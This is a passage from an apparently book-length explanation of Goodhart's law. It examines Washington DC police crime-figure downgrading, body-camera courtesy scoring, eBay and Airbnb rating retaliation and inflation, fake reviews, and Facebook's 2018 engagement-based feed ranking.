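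Five days after the Republicans published their account, House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) gave the Democratic staff's account of the same interviews. It quoted a commander who said they had never experienced pressure to relabel crimes and another who denied even indirect pressure to use the intermediate offences. Commanders said that labels change routinely as witnesses and video turn up. One said that a commander who hides crime risks losing officers to other districts. That risk discourages gaming, but only weakly if a commander fears losing the job before losing the officers. The Republicans had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check either party's selection from them.

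### Pressure, orders and honest corrections

The federal prosecutor for Washington, Jeanine Pirro, had reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Fox News quoted her conclusion that "a significant number of reports had been misclassified", which made crime look lower than it was, but she found no grounds for criminal charges. According to a leaked draft from her office, described in FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, some witnesses knew of deliberate downgrading for years before Smith became chief, and the pressure had grown a great deal under her. A former sergeant, Charlotte Djossou, had sued the department in 2020, and the Free Beacon reported that her case included internal emails telling officers to downgrade thefts and assaults.

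The draft gave less support to the Republicans' main example. As the House Oversight Committee Democrats pointed out, it identified only six incidents wrongly labelled as endangerment with a firearm, and none of the six should have been labelled assault with a dangerous weapon. It also listed ten aggravated assaults that should have been labelled endangerment with a firearm. If those counts are right, the shooting the commander described was not one of a large number of hidden gun assaults.

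The department's 554-page internal investigation, completed in the spring of 2026, is still unpublished. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data, 13 of whom could lose their jobs. Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences and said he did so for accuracy. Captain George Donigian had reclassified 360 thefts as "taking property without right". He admitted that he had labelled crimes as less serious than they were, and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment" at crime briefings.

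Donigian's admission settles that some downgrading was deliberate, but there is still disagreement about who wanted it. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Demands All Records from Completed Internal Investigation* (2026) repeats the Republican claim that Smith pressured commanders to manipulate the figures and at times directed them to. The Democrats say nobody directed them. According to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*, internal investigators concluded that Smith's treatment of her subordinates had a "drastic and negative effect", but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. Smith, who resigned in December 2025, has always denied manipulating figures. The difference hardly matters for Goodhart's law, because a chief who humiliates subordinates over nine numbers and ignores the rest gives them a reason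 to lower those nine without being told how.

The inspector general's report of July 2026 could not resolve the question of intent, and two news outlets drew opposite conclusions from it. Crozier (2026), in *DC agency confirms police rigged crime stats the Left pinned against Trump*, took it as confirmation of rigging. According to the summary of WTOP News' *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026), the report found no evidence of intentional manipulation. But the inspectors had set out to examine the department's safeguards, not to test past figures. They found that officers could change the label on an approved report without getting anyone else's approval or telling the original author. Some interviewees described supervisors who steered labels to match the crime trends they wanted.

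### Did crime fall?

Crime in Washington, D.C. almost certainly fell, though probably by less than the published figures suggest. Homicides fell 32% in 2024 and kept falling. Jeff Asher, a crime analyst quoted in *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), trusts those figures because they closely match the numbers sent to the FBI, and their trend follows an independent record of shootings and the health department's data on gun injuries. He thinks the police department's public website overstates the overall decline in crime, but its reports to the FBI do not. Robberies also fell at similar rates across the city, which a single dishonest commander could not have caused. Even the commander who complained most about pressure told Congress, citing personal experience, that crime was down from 2023.

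Crime can fall even while the published figures are too low, and the two sides often argued without addressing each other's claims on this point. If a department hides the same share of crime every year, its figures will be too low but will still show the correct percentage change. If it hides a growing share, its figures will exaggerate the fall. For example, suppose real offences drop from 1,000 to 700 while the share mislabelled rises from 5% to 15%. The published count then drops from 950 to 595, a fall of 37% instead of 30%. Something like this may have happened in Washington, since the prosecutors' witnesses said that pressure had increased.

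The known cases of downgrading do not explain most of the decline. Donigian's 360 thefts are a small part of a category with well over 10,000 offences a year, and thefts do not count towards violent crime. Downgrading could have had a larger effect within a single district. A lieutenant told internal investigators that it explained the whole reduction in the 7th District, in the south-east of the city, but this is one officer's opinion, and he disliked working for the commander.

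The Council on Criminal Justice (2026), a think tank, found that homicides fell 41% and carjackings 63% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while aggravated assaults rose 45%. Officers who now expect someone to check their labels may be recording assaults that they would once have called something else, or assaults may really have increased. Hospital records of assault injuries could help to separate these explanations, because police officers don't classify those injuries.

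None of this shows whether Washington's residents became less willing to call the police. Pirro told Fox News that when the police under-report crime, they send too few officers to the places that need them, so people feel unprotected and stop reporting. That is plausible, but she offered no figures. Residents were already unlikely to report gunfire. Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac compared the city's gunfire sensors with its emergency calls in 2016 and found that only about one gunfire incident in eight led to a call reporting shots. Sensors make mistakes, but repeating that comparison for the years before and after 2023 would come close to measuring cooperation directly, without surveying the police or the public.

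### Checking the count

Until about 2013, a unit outside the patrol command checked whether the labels on Washington's crime reports matched the written descriptions, and could send reports back. The police department disbanded the unit during a change of computer systems and did not replace it. Responsibility for the checks passed to the district commanders, who were also judged by the results. In July 2026 the department agreed to set up a new independent unit, which it expects to be fully working by the new year.

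The department rejected one of the inspectors' recommendations, to compare emergency calls with the crime reports that follow. It argued that the two often differ for innocent reasons, because call operators use broad categories and know little about the law. That is true, but a reviewer who reads only finished reports will never find a crime that wasn't recorded. In August 2025 a dispatcher questioned a police supervisor's instruction to record three calls under one case number, and they turned out to be three separate burglaries. The supervisor had apparently made an honest mistake, which came to light only because the dispatcher asked.

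England and Wales have tried the method that Washington rejected. In 2014 government inspectors traced calls and other reports from the public through to the crime records, and estimated that police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, including about a third of violent ones. After repeated inspections, forces were recording more than 90% within several years. This is probably the best evidence that outside checks, including random audits, can make a crime count more accurate. But recorded violence rose sharply as recording improved, while the national victim survey showed no similar rise, so a force that improves its records needs protection from bad publicity about the increase.

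Victim surveys ask a sample of households about crimes against them, including those they didn't report to the police. The surveys can therefore show whether reporting has fallen, which a police count cannot show. But they are expensive and too small to give monthly figures for a single district, so a police chief cannot use them to run a weekly meeting. They also miss murder victims and most people without a settled home.

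Limits on quotas address the stop count. In 2010 New York State extended its ban on punishing officers who missed ticket quotas to cover arrests and stops. Supervisors could still set "performance goals", and the city's stops peaked at 686,000 the following year. The court case, public pressure and a new mayor did more to reduce stops, and by 2015 the recorded number was below 23,000. Murders fell from 515 in 2011 to 352 in 2015. Many other things changed over those years, and officers may have left some stops unrecorded, but the city evidently did not need as many stops as it made in 2011 to keep murders down.

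Some governments and police forces have tried using public trust as the measure. In 2009 the British government replaced most police targets in England and Wales with a single one, which was to raise the share of people who told a national survey that the police and councils were dealing with local crime. A new government abolished it the next year, too soon to learn much. New York added a "sentiment meter" to CompStat in 2017, which sent residents short questions through their phones. One advantage over crime reports is that officers can't edit the answers. However, if 100 people in a precinct reply, the result can easily be 10 percentage points off by chance, so a chief who ranked precincts on such figures every month would mostly be rewarding luck.

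### Scoring courtesy from body-camera audio

Police body cameras record far more than supervisors can watch, but software can now score what officers say. In 2017, Rob Voigt and colleagues demonstrated one approach using recordings of 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California. They asked people to rate a sample of the officers' remarks for respect, then trained a statistical model to predict those ratings from the officers' words. Thanks, apologies, formal titles and wishes for a safe journey raised the score, while first names and orders to keep hands on the wheel lowered it. The researchers applied the model to the rest of the recordings and found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after adjusting for the reason for the stop and its outcome.

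The Oakland officers had no reason to influence that score, because nobody used it to judge them. Companies now sell similar software for supervising individual officers. The best-known is Truleo, which transcribes the audio and flags very professional and substandard conduct. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, and colleagues tested it in a pre-registered randomised trial in Aurora, Colorado, and Richland County, South Carolina. Feedback from the software improved officers' professionalism, as measured by the software itself.

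Truleo supplied both the treatment and the measure of its effect. An officer who learns that explanations and polite phrases score well may become more considerate, or may just add "sir" to an otherwise unchanged stop, and the transcripts will look much the same. A low score for rudeness also doesn't show whether the officer had a lawful reason for the stop, which mattered so much to the young men in New York. To find out whether the software builds trust, someone independent of the company would have to telephone people after their encounters with officers in both groups, without knowing which group each officer was in.

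Seattle stopped using the Truleo software after its police union objected to the monitoring. Officers who see such a scheme as spying could lose some of their goodwill toward the department, as in the experiments on hidden costs of control, and the Scottish roadside trial suggests that this might in turn affect drivers.

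## Marketplace ratings: mutual reviews, retaliation and inflated scores

Online marketplaces depend on customers to report bad sellers, much as police depend on victims to report crimes. A buyer on eBay usually pays a stranger and then waits for the parcel. As in the helping game, the two will probably never trade again, so a seller who sends a broken camera loses nothing unless other buyers find out. eBay therefore made each trader's ratings from past partners public.

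Writing a rating is itself a small act of cooperation, because the writer gives up time and later customers benefit. Sellers may therefore keep dealing honestly while customers stop reporting honestly, or the other way round.

### How sellers punished complaints

In eBay's early system, buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared on the site immediately. A trader's score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, including ratings received as a buyer and as a seller. Most traders both bought and sold, so a bad rating received as a buyer could hurt their later sales.

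In *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. When both left a bad rating, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so in less than a day.

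Some of those sellers may have had a grievance, because a bad deal can annoy both sides. Better evidence of retaliation comes from 2007, when eBay let buyers add detailed ratings that sellers could see only as averages. Among buyers who gave the lowest detailed ratings, sellers gave negative ratings in return to 47% of those who also complained publicly, but to only 0.4% of those who left a positive public rating.

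Retaliation also gave sellers leverage. Traders could withdraw their ratings if both agreed, and a buyer who had just received a negative rating had a reason to agree. As with image scoring in the helping game, people who acted against a cheat damaged their own reputations.

Both sides left bad ratings in only about 1% of the transactions that both had rated, but fear of retaliation probably kept many more buyers from complaining. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood estimated from the pattern of missing ratings that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. On eBay's American site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were not positive.

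Reciprocity also helped eBay record successful deals, because buyers often returned a rating when the seller rated them first. A reform that stopped all reciprocity might have left eBay with more honest ratings but far fewer of them.

### Two repairs in the laboratory

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels advised eBay on two possible reforms. One was to seal each rating until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. The other was to keep the open ratings and add detailed ones that only buyers could give and that sellers could not trace.

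They tested both with 192 students, who traded for 60 rounds under the old system or one of the new ones. In each round, three students bid for an item. The seller saw the price and then chose the quality, from 0 to 100%. The winner's payment went through automatically, so a seller never had a legitimate reason to leave a bad rating.

| | Old system | Sealed ratings | Old system plus hidden seller ratings |
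|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left an open rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Change in total gains from trade | | +16% | +27% |

Hidden ratings made the scores more informative, and sellers responded by sending better goods. Retaliation had therefore reduced honest dealing in these student markets, as well as the information in the scores. The 16% gain under sealed ratings could be due to chance, and sealing also reduced the number of ratings.

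RentACoder, a website where clients hired programmers, had already adopted sealed ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed. On eBay's Brazilian site, which also sealed ratings, 19% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. That is close to Dellarocas and Wood's estimate of true dissatisfaction, although Brazil's postal service or trading habits could also explain the Brazilian figure.

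### eBay disarms its sellers

eBay chose the hidden seller ratings and introduced them worldwide in 2007. In May 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all.

Researchers could use the detailed ratings to test whether service then improved. A rise in open complaints could have meant only that buyers had become braver, but sellers had never been able to trace the detailed ratings, so buyers had no new reason to be more or less candid in them. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used these ratings to measure buyers' satisfaction and found that it rose, especially with sellers who had previously been rated poorly. Sellers did not leave eBay at a higher rate, so Klein and colleagues concluded that the poorly rated sellers had started to behave better.

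Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, also found that quality improved, but they attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing market share. The two studies' explanations partly overlap, because a bad seller can lose business without closing their account. eBay changed the rule for everyone at once, so both studies rely largely on before-and-after comparisons, which other features eBay introduced in 2008 could have affected. Still, both found that buyers got better service once they could complain safely.

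### Airbnb's sealed reviews

Airbnb faced the same problem with hosts and guests, and tested a solution in a randomised experiment in May and June 2014. Some hosts and their guests kept the old system, in which each review appeared as soon as it was submitted. For the rest, Airbnb hid both reviews until both sides had submitted theirs or two weeks had passed since checkout.

In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) report that the share of guests' reviews with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. In *Tit for Tat?*, Holtz and Fradkin (2020) add that guests left 31% fewer one-star ratings, probably because they could no longer retaliate against a host's criticism. Guests wrote about 2% more reviews and hosts about 10% more. Many seem to have written a review mainly to see what the other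 person had said about them, so Airbnb avoided the drop in participation expected from the laboratory results.

The reviews became a little more honest, but the average rating fell by only 0.25%. Bad hosts should have lost bookings if better information had helped guests avoid them, but the researchers found no such loss, Mantica reports in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*. Airbnb still adopted sealed reviews for the whole site that July.

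In another experiment, Airbnb offered some guests a $25 coupon for leaving a review. The coupons drew reviews from many guests who would otherwise not have left one, and the share of five-star ratings fell by eight percentage points. But *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) found no improvement in how well the market worked.

Sealing a review stops a host from retaliating with a bad rating, but a guest can still feel sorry for a friendly host and be reluctant to leave a low rating, which may be the larger problem.

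### Why scores keep rising

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied about ten years of ratings from a large online market for freelance work, such as programming and data entry. Employers and workers had always rated each other without being able to see the other's rating first. Even so, the share of jobs that earned a perfect five stars grew from 33% to 85%. Average scores also rose in four other online marketplaces.

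Ratings can rise because workers improve or because raters become more lenient. To separate the two, Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. Between 2006 and 2016 the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the program predicted only 4.25 from the comments. So 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or about 68%, looks like inflation.

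They consider this a minimum, because comments may have become more flattering too. But such a program tends to predict scores close to the average of the reviews it learned from, so it may miss part of a real improvement. An earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), put the share at at least 35% to 45%. The exact figure is uncertain, but standards clearly fell. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

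In a ten-month experiment, the website also asked employers for an additional rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. About 15% said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28% publicly gave more than four stars. During the experiment, private scores gradually fell while public scores for the same jobs rose.

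In March 2015 the website started to publish each worker's average private rating. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so workers couldn't tell which employer had given which rating. The ratings immediately began to rise compared with the written comments, although employers who feared only retaliation should have stayed candid. The average gap was small, 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, but it widened over time. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers don't want to harm a worker's prospects. They also note that workers may have started telling employers how much the private rating mattered.

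### When four stars becomes an insult

Filippas and colleagues describe the employer's choice with a simple condition. After bad work, an employer reports honestly if

b > c × Δw

Here b is the value the employer places on telling the truth, Δw is the pay the worker loses because of a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss the employer feels, whether from guilt or fear of trouble.

How much a worker loses from a bad rating depends on how other employers rate. Suppose ratings are only good or bad, half of the workers succeed at 80% of their jobs, and the other half succeed at 20%. A successful job is worth 1. If every employer rates honestly, the next employer will pay 0.68 to a worker with a good rating and 0.32 to one with a bad rating, so a bad rating costs the worker 0.36. If almost every employer gives good ratings regardless of the work, a good rating carries no information and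 its holder gets 0.50, which is only 0.18 more than a worker with a bad rating gets.

In this version, each employer who lies makes it less harmful for the others to tell the truth, which limits leniency. On a five-star scale, leniency can lead to more leniency. A four-star rating does no damage when most workers average 4.0, but it marks a worker as below standard once most average 4.8. A considerate employer who thinks the work was good then has to give five, which raises the average further. Filippas and colleagues offer this as the reason scores keep climbing, although their two-rating model can't represent it.

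Ride-hailing companies speed up the process by removing drivers with low averages. Suppose a company removes any driver whose average over the last 100 ratings falls below 4.6, a figure that news reports in the mid-2010s often gave for Uber. A driver with 60 five-star ratings and 40 four-star ratings has an average of

(60 × 5 + 40 × 4) / 100 = 4.6

and sits exactly on the line. One more four-star rating in place of a five would end the driver's work. Ten one-star ratings and 90 five-star ratings also average 4.6, so forty passengers who thought the ride was good can do as much damage as ten who were furious. A driver whom everybody rated "good", at four stars, would be far below the limit.

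A driver's rating also depends on luck. Suppose each passenger has a 35% chance of giving four stars and otherwise gives five. The driver's long-run average is 4.65, above the 4.6 cutoff, but about one set of 100 ratings in eight will average below 4.6. With 500 ratings, the chance is less than 1%. Averaging over more ratings protects drivers from bad luck, but it also takes longer to show that a driver has become careless. European Union rules on platform work, which member states had to adopt by December 2026, require a human to make the decision to remove a worker.

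Passengers who know about the cut-off have a good reason to give five stars unless something went badly wrong. Filippas and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received a perfect rating. Passengers mostly use the five-point scale to indicate whether the company should consider getting rid of the driver.

### Why inflation is hard to reverse

One remedy for inflated scores is to change the wording of the rating scale. In an experiment on an online labour market, Garg and Johari (2018, *Designing Informative Rating Systems*) replaced the usual scale with descriptions such as "the best I have ever hired". Employers who would routinely give five stars were less willing to make that claim, and the ratings became more spread out. But Garg and Johari warn that many remedies work at first and then fade as customers' habits change. If employers eventually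 describe every competent worker as the best they have ever hired, the new scale will have the same problem as the old one.

Platforms also have mixed motives for correcting inflated scores. Decker (2022) reports in *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* that over 71% of American Airbnb listings displayed five stars in 2019. In Decker's model, giving the same top rating to every adequate listing increases Airbnb's market share and profits, because guests consider more of its listings instead of booking a hotel. Like the authorities Goodhart described, an organisation that could correct a distorted measure may prefer to leave it alone.

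### What the ratings still do

When 85% of jobs earn five stars, employers can't use the stars to tell excellent workers from adequate ones, and no statistical correction can recover a difference that nobody recorded. This inflation hurts new users most, because they may not know that 4.6 is a poor score.

Customers have also become less candid, which is a loss of cooperation because their reports help strangers. There is much less evidence that service has got worse. In the freelance market, the written comments suggest that work improved over the decade, although the private ratings slipped during the ten months they cover.

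Bad ratings still hurt sellers, partly because they are rare. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that an eBay seller's sales grew by about 7% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 7% a week afterwards. Saeedi (2019), in *Reputation and adverse selection*, found that reputation explained much of the variation in prices on eBay, so buyers evidently still learn something from it.

Susan Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo and Bharat Chandar measured the quality of Uber rides in 2019 using data from drivers' phones, such as hard braking and speeding, instead of passengers' opinions. UberX drivers drove better than taxi drivers who took bookings through the same app, and drivers responded when Uber warned them that their rating had fallen too low. A crude score can therefore still encourage good service. It may work well enough for identifying drivers who need a warning even when it is nearly useless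 for ranking the many who never need one.

### Fake reviews

On websites that let anyone post a review, not just customers, a business can praise itself or attack a competitor. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier looked for fake reviews in 2014 by comparing hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, which anyone could write, with those on Expedia, which accepted them only from customers. Hotels near a competitor with a strong incentive to cheat had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, and concluded that restaurants faked reviews to improve their own reputations and damage their rivals.

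Accepting reviews only from customers makes fraud more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2022) followed products on Amazon whose sellers used Facebook groups to recruit reviewers. The recruits bought the product, posted five stars and got their money back. Ratings and sales rose, but when the recruiting stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many of the products had disappointed real buyers.

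*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* measured the harm from fake reviews in an experiment with 10,000 people in Britain. Participants chose among five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon. Fake praise for the worst product made people more likely to choose it, and the estimated loss was about 12 cents for every dollar spent. This kind of gaming distorts the score and also diverts money from honest sellers to dishonest ones.

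Language models have removed most of the work of writing fake reviews and made them hard to detect from their wording. In a 2025 study by Weiyao Meng and colleagues, people trying to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones were right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and language models did no better.

Regulators have responded by banning fake reviews. A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024, prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including those generated by AI. Britain followed in April 2025 and also requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. Its competition authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

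Acting against the software as well is more controversial. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission barred the company Rytr from offering a tool that produced detailed reviews from very little input, but it cancelled the order in December 2025. Such a tool can help a guest describe a real stay in a second language, so a website that deleted all machine-written text would also delete honest reviews. It is better to check whether the reviewer paid for the product and whether the seller secretly refunded the money, but refunds arranged outside the website are hard to trace.

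## Facebook's 2018 feed: points for meaningful social interactions

Facebook counts the comments people leave on friends' posts and uses such counts to decide which posts other people see. The commenters are usually just talking, whereas a passenger who gives a driver four stars knows that this is a rating. Platforms use the term engagement for recorded actions such as likes, comments, shares and time spent. In 2018 Facebook tried to turn engagement into a measure of how well its users were connecting with one another.

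### Two reasons for the change

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of posts, ordered by software. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the feed would start to favour posts likely to get friends talking, such as requests for advice or travel tips. Posts from friends and family would rank above those from publishers and businesses. Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so Facebook had foreseen at least one kind of gaming.

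Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and presented this as a sacrifice for the sake of their wellbeing.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents that revealed another motive for the change. The Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz wrote in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had all fallen during 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never worked out the cause of the decline, though they suspected that professional videos were crowding out ordinary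 people's posts.

A feed that got friends talking would have served both aims. But Facebook judged the feed's success by counting interactions, and that count can recover even if the conversations get worse.

### The points

According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff put together the first version of the new metric in just over a month at the end of 2017. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who was responding than about the form of the response. Staff also used experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they got extra likes or comments. The metric's weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting.

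The leaked accounts agree on the smaller weights but not on all the larger ones.

| Action | Metz | Hagey and Horwitz | CBS News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Saying you will attend an event | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Significant comment in words only | 30 | 30 | 15 |

The last column comes from CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, which gives 30 points only to comments, messages and reshares that include a photo, video or link. The versions may differ because the reporters read documents from different dates, since Facebook revised the formula several times. In Metz's version, a comment, even an insult, counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. A one-word comment such as "Congratulations!" would not qualify.

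Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the people were. The factor was 0.5 for interactions between members of the same group and 0.3 for those between strangers.

Suppose a post with family news gets 100 likes and 10 significant comments, so it scores 100 + 10 × 30 = 400 points. Another post starts a quarrel and gets 20 likes, 60 angry reactions and 80 significant comments, so it scores 20 + 60 × 5 + 80 × 30 = 2,720 points. The table shows how the two compare under other assumptions.

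| | Family news | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Full points for both | 400 | 2,720 |
| Comments worth 15 points | 250 | 1,520 |
| Only strangers take part in the quarrel | 400 | 816 |
| Angry reactions worth nothing | 400 | 2,420 |

The quarrel outscores the family news under every set of weights, so the disagreement about weights matters little here. Even after the discount for strangers, the quarrel gets twice as many points. Removing the angry reactions barely lowers its score, because comments supply 88% of its points. Facebook had to rank a post before its comments came in, so its software predicted how people would respond. A post that looked likely to start a quarrel would get the same advantage.

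### What Facebook's staff recorded

The change did some good. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts shared by close friends more trustworthy and more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Accounts based on the leaks conflict on whether people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Hagey and Horwitz say they did, while Metz describes a 2019 research note according to which people spent more time looking at their feeds.

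In the summer of 2018, however, Facebook repeatedly surveyed its users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One of his examples was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti said his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so it had its own reason to dislike the change. But a Facebook researcher then checked BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and websites, and found that links with more negative comments got more clicks.

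Political parties in several countries made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning.

Facebook's researchers also found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". A reshared post can reach people who neither know nor follow its author. The survey behind the metric had already found that many users cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw it as something between the person resharing and that person's friends.

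The company replied that the ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman said the change was no "sea change", since the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. The leak contains many posts by individual employees, and a former member of the company's integrity staff explained in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* why outsiders can easily misread them.

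### Choosing quarrels and producing them

The new ranking could make the feed angrier in two ways. It could show more of the quarrels people were already having, even if nobody changed what they wrote. Or authors could learn which posts ranked well and write more like them. The first is a fault in how Facebook selected posts. It resembles extremal Goodhart, because a few friendly comments may be a good sign but 80 often mean a fight. The second is adversarial Goodhart, and it changes how people treat one another.

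The Polish estimate is evidence of the second effect, but it comes from a party with an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for the party's own attacks. Complaints from competing parties in several countries are more convincing together than any one alone. A CBS News report also quotes a Facebook researcher who wrote in December 2019 that users were posting "ever more outrageous things" to get comments and reactions. Commenters could contribute without meaning to, since someone who called a post disgusting in a comment did not know that the software would count this as a meaningful interaction and show them more posts like it.

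In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, outside researchers Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts from pages and groups that about 1,100 American users followed, and compared them with a forecast of what would have happened without the 2018 ranking change. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth. These increases are relative, so a share of 18% would have risen to about 21% in the first year. The number of political posts hardly changed, which implies that the pages and groups posted less about everything else. Zaman and colleagues think the new ranking filtered out non-political posts. However, their data cover what the pages and groups published, not what appeared in anyone's feed, so the decline may instead reflect people giving up on non-political posts after losing their audience.

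Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* uses Meta's own data on 35 large American news outlets. The gap in engagement between unreliable and reliable outlets was stable before January 2018, then jumped in favour of the unreliable ones at the time of the change. Shaw attributes this to the multipliers for closeness. People run less risk of being challenged over a dubious story if mostly like-minded friends will see it. The part of the formula meant to favour real friendships may have made people less careful about what they told their friends. Shaw had to allow for a separate update that Facebook introduced at about the same time to favour trusted news sources.

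Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that local Republican parties' posts got twice as many total shares as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. They regard the ranking change only as a possible cause.

### An audit of Twitter

The best evidence that ranking by engagement selects hostile posts comes from Twitter. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order.

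The tweets that Twitter's software chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after reading the chosen tweets.

Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so the ranking that increased time spent also showed people political tweets they said they wanted less.

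The comparison accounts for whom people follow, so it comes close to isolating the software's selection from the users' own choices. It provides little evidence of how authors respond to ranking, since both sets of posts came from authors who'd had years to learn what Twitter's ranking favoured. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and Twitter's formula differed from Facebook's. But both companies ranked posts partly by predicted replies and reshares, so Facebook's feed probably selected hostile posts in a similar way.

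### The 2020 election experiments

If hostile posts make people feel worse about their opponents, removing the ranking should make them feel better. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, and university researchers tested this during the 2020 American election by changing volunteers' feeds for three months. One experiment replaced the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one, and another removed reshared posts from Facebook. The third, with more than 23,000 people, reduced posts from like-minded sources by one-third.

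NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that the changes greatly affected what people saw and how much they engaged, but had no notable effect on their political attitudes. The chronological feed did not detectably change affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party.

The ranked feed's content by 2020 is part of the explanation. Michigan Public (2023) reported that it contained less political content than the chronological feed and less content from sources Facebook considered untrustworthy, but also less moderate content. Switching to the chronological feed therefore spared volunteers some of the harm but exposed them to other harm that the ranking had been limiting. Facebook had also begun to repair the 2018 formula before the experiments started, so they did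 not test its original form.

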